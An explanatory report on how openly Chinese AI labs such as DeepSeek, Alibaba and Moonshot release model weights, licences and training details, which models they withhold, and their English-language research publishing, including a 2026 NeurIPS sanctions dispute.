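# Chinese AI labs' open models and English-language papers, and what they show about the labs' aims

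## What does it mean for an AI lab to be open?

Several of China's leading AI developers let anyone download their language models and describe in English-language papers how they built them. The leading US developers keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Some people conclude from this that a company that gives its work away cannot be trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Whether the conclusion holds depends a good deal on what the companies give away, and that has begun to change. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the most advanced models. The Beijing start-up Moonshot still released its large model Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November, but Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without offering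 a download.

### Weights

A language model is, at bottom, a very large file of numbers. During training a program adjusts these numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials, and most of what the model has learned sits in their settings. (People also call them parameters, and measure a model's size by counting them.)

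People can use a closed model only through the developer's app or API, a paid interface that lets other programs send requests to the developer's servers. The customer sends text and gets text back. The developer sees each request, sets the price, and can refuse to answer, change the model or withdraw it.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machines with no connection to the developer. They can keep confidential data in-house, stay on the same version for as long as they like, and inspect the model's internal workings. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and, if the licence allows, sell the result. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Model Openness Framework* that the developer, in exchange, loses the ability to take the model back or monitor what people do with it. For instance, the developer cannot stop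 a user from training away the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

In practice, a model's size limits what people can do with its public weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Few people own a machine with that much memory, so many users of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) will use it through a company's servers even when the weights are public. With public weights, that company doesn't have to be the model's developer.

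China's draft export controls also distinguish between holding a model and using one. They would restrict transfers of some advanced models' weights, but *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that they would not cover access to certain services through APIs, websites and apps.

### What a lab can disclose

Weights are one item among several, and a lab decides on each separately.

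| Item | What it consists of | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Run and modify the model |
| Licence | The legal terms on the release | Know whether they may sell, alter or pass on the model |
| Running code | Software that loads the weights and produces answers | Use the model without writing that software themselves |
| Architecture | The layout of the calculation | Build compatible tools, or copy the design |
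| Training method | The stages of training, their settings and, at best, the code | Repeat the process or improve on it |
| Training data | The texts, or an account of their sources and filtering | Look for copied or biased material, and try to rebuild the model |
| Safety tests | The dangers the lab tested for, and the results | Judge the risks before using the model |
| Unreleased models | What the lab keeps for itself or sells only through an API | See how far the released model lags behind the lab's best |

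White and colleagues divide a release more finely, into 17 components, and sort releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including a technical report. A technical report is a paper, usually not peer-reviewed, that describes a model's design, training and test results. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The highest adds the training data and copies of the weights saved during training. White and colleagues also separate two meanings of "open". "Completeness" is how many of the components a lab releases, and "openness" is whether the licences let people use them freely. In 2024, they found that most producers released only the architecture and the final weights.

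Licences can restrict how people use the models they download. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. This condition is mild, but White and colleagues do not accept modified licences that add restrictions, so on a strict reading K2 would not qualify even for their lowest class.

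*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure and provides the clearest evidence that a lab can be open about some things and closed about others. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 each earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, but only 17% of the points for how the company acquired its training data. R1 earned 20% of the points for risks, and Qwen3 earned none. Anthropic's Claude 4, a closed model, showed nearly the opposite pattern, earning 25% for information about the model, 60% for risks and 80% for the measures taken against them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which all made their models' weights available, averaged 30 points out of 100, compared with about 41 for all 13 developers.

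These scores describe models from the first half of 2025, and they are probably biased toward companies that cooperated. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek submitted a report, so the researchers searched public documents in English and Chinese instead. Still, the gap between a single company's scores on model information and on risks is too wide to be explained by whether it cooperated.

Studies also differ on what counts as open "code". Meinhardt and colleagues list code among the open parts of R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but Wan and colleagues gave only IBM the point for code in their index. The two findings are compatible because the index gives that point only for code that lets outsiders train the model as well as run it.

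Unreleased models are the hardest part of openness to score, though they may matter more than published ones for working out a lab's aims. White and colleagues classify one release at a time, so a lab could release all 17 components of one model, withhold a much better one, and still reach the highest class. The transparency index includes a point for a roadmap of future models, but it too scores each company on a single flagship model.

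### Open weights and open source

Companies, officials and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a higher bar for AI in a definition it adopted in 2024. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, and to make those freedoms real the developer must supply three things:

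- the parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot share, provided it describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered it. InfoQ (2024) notes that the definition also does not prescribe a particular licensing mechanism, since the law on data and parameters remains unsettled. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, matched the proposed definition to 11 of White and colleagues' 17 components, which places the definition well above releasing only the weights and below full open science.

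R1 and Qwen3 fall short of this standard. Wan and colleagues gave each model one point out of five on the properties of its training data, for stating how much data there was. Neither model came with the full training code. The accurate term for both is "open-weight", because anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer keeps private. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warns in Scientific American that organisations that adopt such a model may not know what is in it.

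### Mixture of experts, training compute, distillation

Many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many smaller blocks, the "experts", and a routing mechanism picks a few of them to process each piece of text. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any one piece of text. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much calculation each piece of text takes. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the design appeals to Chinese developers partly because US export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

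Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data. A model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shivam gives one of the thresholds in China's draft controls as 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 35 times higher. Outsiders often have to rely on such estimates. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM and Writer stated the compute for their final training run.

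Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used R1's step-by-step answers to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The method needs only the answers, so a customer can also try it on a closed model through its API, and a developer that keeps its weights private may still reveal some of what they contain. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, but Moonshot disputes that K3's performance came from distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*.

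### The companies

Eight Chinese developers come up most often in the debate, and they live on quite different money.

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and relied on its funding until it took outside investment in 2026.
- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group, pays for its Qwen models out of its own business.
- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up founded in 2023 with investors that include Alibaba and Tencent.
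- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models; it came out of Tsinghua University, took money from large technology companies and state entities, and listed in Hong Kong in 2026.
- MiniMax is a start-up that raised private capital and also listed in Hong Kong in 2026.
- Tencent, the listed group behind the messaging app WeChat, funds its Hunyuan models mainly from games, advertising and payments.
- ByteDance, the privately held company behind the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, lives mostly on advertising.
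- Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones, household devices and electric cars, funds its MiMo models from those sales.

The start-ups' finances have changed quickly. In July 2026, Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* put DeepSeek's first outside funding round at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), based on a regulatory filing. By October, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* put the figure at about 100 billion yuan, citing unnamed sources. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Alibaba and Tencent each build their own models and also hold stakes in competing start-ups.

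### Three kinds of race

People use "the AI race" for at least three activities, and evidence of one easily passes for evidence of another.

Much of the labs' openness is competition for customers, which doesn't require a view about AGI. The Straits Times reported that the share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai fell when DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September 2026. DeepSeek's low prices put its rivals' sales at risk.

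Companies and governments also compete to spread their technology, so that other people build on their models whether or not those people pay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to Scientific American about Kimi K3, described open weights as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have already built. A hosting company that runs Kimi on its own servers may widen Moonshot's reach while sending it little or no revenue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) uses "race" largely in this sense when it says openness has won Chinese labs global adoption and brand recognition but reduced their revenue.

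Racing to AGI means trying to reach it before rivals in the belief that being first will be decisive. A lab can pursue AGI without holding that belief. Before DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he put AGI development ahead of short-term profit and planned to keep building open-source models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. If he meant it, DeepSeek is pursuing AGI and sees no conflict between that and releasing its models. The remark doesn't show whether he thinks it matters who gets there first.

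Publishing weights helps a lab spread its technology. It could raise or lower the lab's sales, because it attracts developers but also lets other hosts undercut the lab's own service. People take it as evidence that a lab is not racing to AGI because it appears to help competitors, but how much it helps them depends on what the lab withholds. Rivals gain much less than the word "open" suggests when a lab releases a finished model without its training data or training code and keeps a stronger model private.

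Economists call an action a costly signal when it reveals intent because someone with a different intent would lose too much by taking it. What each release shows about a Chinese lab's aims therefore depends on whether a lab racing to AGI would have released the same thing.

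## Which models have Chinese labs released, and which have they withheld?

Since 2023, Chinese labs have released the weights of most of their best-known language models, including some of the largest, but for much of that time they have kept other models for their own services. From January 2025, Alibaba withheld the weights of every version of its top model, Qwen-Max, until it released one in August 2026. It withheld the next version that November.

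The table lists the main language models, whether or not people could download them, plus a few smaller ones for comparison. B and T stand for billions and trillions of parameters. A single figure means the model uses all its parameters on every piece of text, and a dash marks a size that isn't firmly established.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Total / active parameters | Weights released? | Licence |
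|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Alibaba | Aug 2023 | 7B | Yes | Own, with a user threshold |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | DeepSeek | Nov 2023 | 67B | Yes | Own, with banned uses |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | Yes | Own, with banned uses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | 671B / 37B | Yes | MIT |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba | Jan 2025 | – | No | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | Apr 2025 | 235B / 22B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
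| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Jul 2025 | 1T / 32B | Yes | Modified MIT |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Sep 2025 | 1T / – | No | |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | Oct 2025 | 230B / 10B | Yes | MIT |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Dec 2025 | 309B / 15B | Yes | MIT |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Feb 2026 | 744B / 40B | Yes | MIT |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | Feb 2026 | 397B / 17B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | Z.ai | Spring 2026 | – | No | |
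| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | Spring 2026 | – | No | |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | Spring 2026 | – | No | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | Apr 2026 | 27B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | Yes | MIT |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | – | No | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 Jul 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Yes, on 27 Jul | Own, with revenue thresholds |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 Aug 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | Yes, on 12 Aug (text only) | Own, with a revenue threshold |
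| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 14 Aug 2026 | 27B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | Aug 2026 | 125B / 6B | Yes | Own, with limits on hosting |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 Oct 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Yes, on 4 Nov | Own, with revenue thresholds |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 Nov 2026 | 2.4T / 71B | No | |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences. Both let people use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright and licence notices. Apache 2.0 also covers patents. The other licences in the table add the developer's own conditions.

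### Labs that kept releasing their largest models

DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023, three months after Alibaba released Qwen-7B. Its licences became looser as its models grew. It released V3 under its own licence, which banned a list of uses, including military ones. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence. It used MIT again in April 2026 for V4 Pro, which is more than twice the size of V3. That September it released V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model in its smaller and cheaper line.

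Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence in February 2026 and later released more models in the series, up to GLM-5.3. MiniMax and Xiaomi similarly released the smaller M2 and MiMo-V2-Flash. By autumn, Xiaomi's newer MiMo-V2.6-Pro was near the top of the open-weight rankings. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership amid paid influencer*, lists the Xiaomi model and an updated V4.1 Flash among those that K3.1 Pro overtook on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

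Tencent is harder to classify. In November 2024 it released the weights of Hunyuan-Large, a model with 389 billion parameters, under a licence that doesn't apply in the European Union. Its newest model, Hy4, came out at the start of November 2026 and can process visual input and operate a computer. The launch alone doesn't show whether anyone can download Hy4, so the table omits it.

### ByteDance, Kuaishou and video

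ByteDance, by contrast, has mostly kept its flagship models closed. It offers the models behind its chatbot Doubao through its own apps and cloud service. In August 2025 it released Seed-OSS, a side project with 36 billion parameters, as an open language model under Apache 2.0. Thorbecke's claim in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, a Bloomberg opinion column from April 2026, that ByteDance "has always kept its models closed" is therefore slightly too strong.

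The best-known Chinese video generators are closed as well. ByteDance sells access to Seedance, and Kuaishou sells access to Kling. MiniMax has released open language models but offers its Hailuo video models only as a service.

Chinese labs have released some video models and withheld others. Tencent released the weights of HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 two months later. But in September 2025, Alibaba offered Wan 2.5 only through its own services, about half a year before people began writing about a Chinese retreat from openness. Counting only language models would therefore overstate how open these companies are.

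### Alibaba's two tracks

Alibaba says it has released more than 460 models in its Qwen family, with over 3 billion downloads, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

Alibaba Cloud released its early Qwen models under the *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), which allowed commercial use but required companies whose products had more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. By April 2025, when it released Qwen3, Alibaba had moved its main releases to the Apache 2.0 license. That summer, VentureBeat described the Qwen family as mostly released under permissive terms.

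But people couldn't download Alibaba's largest models, which it named "Max". The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* traces this closed line from January 2025 to Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba announced at its cloud summit in May 2026. So for most of the period in which Qwen became the standard example of Chinese openness, the public couldn't download Alibaba's best model. Qwen3-Max, for example, had about a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest Qwen3 language model that people could download at the time.

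### The turn of April 2026

In spring 2026 Alibaba began to withhold models below the Max tier as well. It offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own services, along with Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles sound and video as well as text. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo, a fast version of GLM-5 for agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

Alibaba had already kept its Max models closed for more than a year before its early-April launch, but it had now stopped releasing its middle tier as well. Thorbecke called the launch a break with the open approach and counted it as Alibaba's third proprietary model, a count that must leave out the Max models. The clearest evidence of the change is Qwen3.7-Plus, a slightly later model that Alibaba also withheld. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) gives it 397 billion parameters, 17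 billion of them active, the same figures as for the Qwen3.5 model that Alibaba had released in February under Apache 2.0.

Alibaba still released some models. According to the log its Qwen model team keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub, it released a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 16 April and a 27-billion-parameter one on 22 April. Thorbecke doubted that Alibaba's shift represented the whole industry and called DeepSeek's next release the real test. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with its weights later that month.

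There is no clear case of a withheld model becoming available later. The GitHub log, which runs to 14 August, lists neither Qwen3.6-Plus nor any model called Qwen3.7. It also omits Qwen3.5-Omni, but that proves little because the log follows the main language series. Z.ai doesn't appear to have released GLM-5-Turbo either, though it kept releasing other GLM-5 models. Alibaba's change of course that summer applied to a new generation of models and didn't extend to the spring models.

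### Were the weights of Qwen3.8-Max released?

Alibaba's own pages show that it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor to Qwen4-Max, although reports on Qwen4-Max in November 2026 give conflicting impressions of how it treated the earlier model. In its press release of 3 August, Alibaba (2026) made Qwen3.8-Max available through its API and promised the weights for the following week. The GitHub log records their release on 12 August on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. In the model card (the page of documentation that comes with a download), Qwen describes this as the first open release of "a Qwen-Max-class model".

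So the weights are public, though they don't make up the whole product. Alibaba released them under a different name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the model card describes Qwen3.8-Max as a version based on that model "with more features". The differences matter in use:

- The downloadable model reads only text, while the hosted one also accepts images.
- The downloadable model writes out its reasoning before every answer, and the user can't turn this off. The hosted one can answer directly, which is faster and cheaper for simple questions.
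- The downloadable model handles about 262,000 tokens of text at a time unless the user extends the limit. The hosted one handles a million by default.
- The hosted model comes with built-in tools.

A company could adapt the open version for its own programmers or lawyers, but if they needed to ask about a diagram, the company would have to go to Alibaba or add another model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on Friday 23 October 2026, a week after the government published its draft export controls. The model went straight into Moonshot's apps and API, and the Kimi launch post promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that date. (Some Chinese reports give 24 October and 5 November, because it was already the next day in Beijing.)

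Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3, its July model, further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to the launch post, this training covered hundreds of fields and used much more computing power than K3 got at the same stage. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the layers that compare every part of a long text with every other part. The new layers compare only a selection of parts, so processing long texts takes less computing power.

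Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Franzen rounds this to 3 trillion. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that about 104 billion are active at a time.

By Moonshot's own tests, the model it released, K3.1 Pro, is close to the best available anywhere. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agent Arena, an independent ranking that infers performance from real users' sessions, put it first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to ITHome. Moonshot also withheld a version with stronger hacking skills, so even K3.1 Pro isn't quite the lab's best model.

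#### The licence

K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge. The newspaper Metro Libre reports two conditions for larger businesses. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro".

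It is easy to confuse the two $20 million thresholds. The one for the display of the name is a monthly figure for a single product. The one for hosting is annual, and it is much easier to cross than it looks. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, whose thresholds match the ones Metro Libre reports, counts the combined revenue of the company and all its affiliates, from any source. A few cases show how these terms would work:

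- A bank that runs the model only for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing, however large the bank is, because the licence exempts internal use.
- A start-up that earns $5 million a year can rent out access to the model without asking.
- A large cloud company has to sign an agreement before it rents out access, even if it expects to earn almost nothing from Kimi.
- A shopping app that uses the model to answer customers' questions doesn't count as a hosting business. It can use the model freely, but must display the name if it has more than 100 million users.

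Kimi K2's modified MIT licence had only the second condition, which requires credit. Moonshot added the hosting condition with K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot also dropped the words "modified MIT" and calls the model "open weight", not "open source". "Open weight" is accurate because a licence with a hosting condition doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

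#### Downloadable, but not at home

Anyone with enough disk space can download K3.1 Pro. Running it is another matter, as ITHome shows with some simple arithmetic. If a computer stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes, 2.8 trillion parameters fill

2.8 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 5.6 terabytes.

Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, a technique called quantisation. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the same parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 44 cards to hold the parameters alone, and the text the model is working on needs memory too.

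The 4-bit figure is closer to the size of what people download. Willison lists Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, and K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters.

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't help much here. At 4 bits, the 104 billion active parameters would take up only 52 gigabytes, but the model uses different experts from one piece of text to the next. A computer that loaded them from an ordinary disk as needed would spend most of its time waiting for the disk.

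In practice, people run models of this size on data-centre machines. Qwen3.8's open weights are slightly smaller, and vLLM's guide to running them, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, gives two set-ups. One uses eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with the weights stored at 4 bits, and the other uses sixteen processors across two machines. A university or a medium-sized company could rent either.

Everyone else has several hosts to choose from. On the day Moonshot released K3, Willison found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most at Moonshot's price. TechNode reports that Huawei announced its own AI chips could run K3.1 Pro as soon as the weights came out.

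### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched it on 16 November. Developers can use it through Alibaba's cloud for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and it is also in Alibaba's own apps. Nobody outside the company can download it. Alibaba promised that smaller, open-weight Qwen4 models would come soon, but TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that the company gave no names, sizes, licence or date. Park (2026) reports in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, that Alibaba's Hugging Face page had no Qwen4 weights a day after the launch.

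Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". Among the earlier Max models, though, Alibaba had released the weights only for Qwen3.8-Max, so that release in August 2026 looks more like the exception than the decision to withhold Qwen4-Max in November. With only one open Max release in nearly two years, it's hard to say which decision reflects a settled policy.

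Qwen4-Max is about as large as its predecessor but has a new design. It has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network and uses 71 billion at a time, down from 95 billion. Park describes three changes:

- Most layers compress the text so far into a summary of fixed size. Every fourth layer looks back at selected passages of the text itself.
- The path that carries information from layer to layer has four parallel branches, and each layer controls what it reads from them and writes to them.
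- A separate table of 328 billion parameters stores information about short sequences of tokens. The model looks up the entries it needs, which adds knowledge with little extra calculation.

Outsiders had already seen much of this design because in August Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Constantin's description of it includes the selective attention to passages, the controls on what passes between layers and a lookup table of 51 billion parameters. Other labs could therefore study the main ideas three months before Alibaba used them in the model it withheld. They couldn't get the trained 2.4-trillion-parameter network, which would be far more expensive to reproduce.

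Alibaba's published test results also give little reason to think it withheld Qwen4-Max because the model was better than anything a rival had released. Park found that Qwen4-Max came first in four of the 16 tests. On DeepSWE, a coding test, it practically tied with K3.1 Pro (75.7 to 75.5), which anyone could have downloaded twelve days earlier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by Alibaba's own measurements, it scored 48.5 and K3.1 Pro scored 67.2.

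Alibaba used its competitors' open weights in the same launch. One chart compares Qwen4-Max, before its final stages of training, with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro on how well they predict text. The test uses the probability a model gives to each successive piece of text, which is hard to obtain without the weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai can't run the same test on Qwen4-Max because they don't have its weights.

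### Patterns in the record

Labs now tend to release the weights of their largest models a week or two after launch. DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model, as Moonshot did with K2, but Kimi K3's weights came 11 days after launch, Qwen3.8-Max's after 9 and K3.1 Pro's after 12. Until the weights are out, customers can get the model only from its developer. The delay is short compared with the more than three months Moonshot took to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so it gives the lab a brief head start on sales but little lead in technology.

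Licences have also become more restrictive, mainly for the most valuable models and for companies that would compete with the developer. Alibaba used three different licences in August 2026. One was Apache 2.0, for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. Another covers the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek reports that it requires companies that host models or sell an "AI work assistant" to get a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months.

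The far smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the strictest licence of the three. A user on the model's Qwen page quoted the licence as requiring anyone who hosts the model or sells work assistants to get a separate licence before any commercial use, however little they earn. Constantin notes that the model may not qualify for the exemption that the European Union's AI Act gives to open-source models. DeepSeek has loosened its terms, moving from a 2023 licence that banned some uses to the plain MIT licence, so restrictive licences aren't a general rule in China.

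Alibaba generally releases its smaller models and withholds its larger ones. It released Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters but withheld Qwen3.6-Plus, and it has promised to release smaller Qwen4 models while withholding Qwen4-Max. Not all labs follow this pattern. Moonshot has twice released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek has released one with 1.6 trillion. The largest released model in the table is larger than any of the withheld ones.

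## What do Chinese labs publish in English, and what do they leave out?

Outsiders can use a model if they have its weights, but to learn how a lab made it, they depend on the lab's papers, which Chinese labs usually write in English. The most detailed papers describe a model's design, its training stages and even some failed experiments. They rarely provide enough of the training data or code for anyone to repeat the work.

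### Where the papers appear

Labs often release a new model with a technical report. They post the report themselves, usually on arXiv, a free online archive that checks papers only lightly, and they decide what goes into it and when it appears.

Research on a single method more often goes to one of the field's big annual conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, and ACL covers language. Outside experts review each submission, and most are rejected. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or about a quarter, according to KrASIA.

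Journals publish more slowly than conferences and play a smaller part in this field, though the conferences include some journal papers. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 that their authors will present at its December meeting.

### Universities write most of them

A widely shared analysis of the ICLR 2026 conference put mainland China's share of papers at 43.7% and the United States' at 31.9%. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, treats these as shares of all 5,356 accepted papers. But The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes the Chinese figure as a share among the top 50 institutions, which would be a narrower result. The Star also reports that the Chinese universities Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking took the top four places.

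Companies contribute far less than universities. Tsinghua alone had 332 papers at ICLR 2026, while Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent had 447 combined. BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* attributes about 75% of Chinese output to universities and research institutes and 25% to companies, led by Alibaba with 137 papers. This split is rough. BestHub's Chinese total of 5,000 is nearly as many papers as the whole conference accepted, so it must count many papers more than once, probably because they have authors at several institutions. BestHub also seems to count the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, as a company.

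The pattern was similar at NeurIPS in 2025. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor. KrASIA reported that Tsinghua had the most papers, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

US institutions still led among the papers that organisers rated most highly. At ICLR they had about 40% of the papers chosen for a talk, compared with about 30% for Chinese institutions. But Chinese researchers also win major awards, at companies as well as universities:

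- At ACL in 2025, DeepSeek and its university co-authors won a best paper award for a method of processing long texts cheaply.
- A member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS 2025, KrASIA reports.
- At ICML 2026 in Seoul, one of the outstanding paper awards went to a university team, led by Gao Huang of Tsinghua. His group studied language models that can fill in words in any order, and found that this freedom, which researchers had regarded as an advantage, made training harder. 鉅亨網's *ICML 2026開幕 擴散模型包攬大獎 DeepSeek成為焦點* (2026) adds that many papers at the conference used DeepSeek-R1 as a point of comparison.

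Paper counts are therefore better evidence about Chinese universities than about the companies that build the best-known models. A small lab can also have a large influence through a single paper, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Why the papers are in English

The big conferences and *Nature* review papers in English. An English paper can reach researchers anywhere, who may then cite it. Publishing in English also helps with hiring. KrASIA describes recruiters at NeurIPS 2025 who spoke English and Chinese and worked for a company with offices in California, Seattle and Beijing. Labs that want foreign developers to build on their models also need documentation those developers can read.

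Chinese institutions reward English publications too. The China Computer Federation keeps a list of recommended international conferences and journals. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official body that represents scientists, has helped pay for researchers to attend NeurIPS and has counted NeurIPS papers in favour of applicants to its programmes.

Companies have so many ordinary reasons to write in English that the choice of language is very weak evidence of their aims. University researchers with no model to sell also write in English. The content of a lab's papers is better evidence, because the lab has much more freedom over what to include than over which language to use.

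### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

In March 2026, US sanctions briefly threatened this arrangement. The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 said the conference would not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions, and it linked to a government search tool for identifying them. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those the rule would have excluded. Neither is one of the eight developers mentioned most often in the debate over open models.

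Chinese organisations responded within days. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned from roles at NeurIPS. According to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026), the China Computer Federation asked Chinese scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. The Chinese Association of Automation said it would remove the conference from its recommended list. CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend the 2026 meeting and said it would no longer count papers from that meeting in applications to its programmes.

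NeurIPS apologised, saying that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It then changed the link and the wording. The Transmitter reports that the new link leads to a US Treasury page on sanctioned people and companies, so the conference still excludes anyone the law requires it to.

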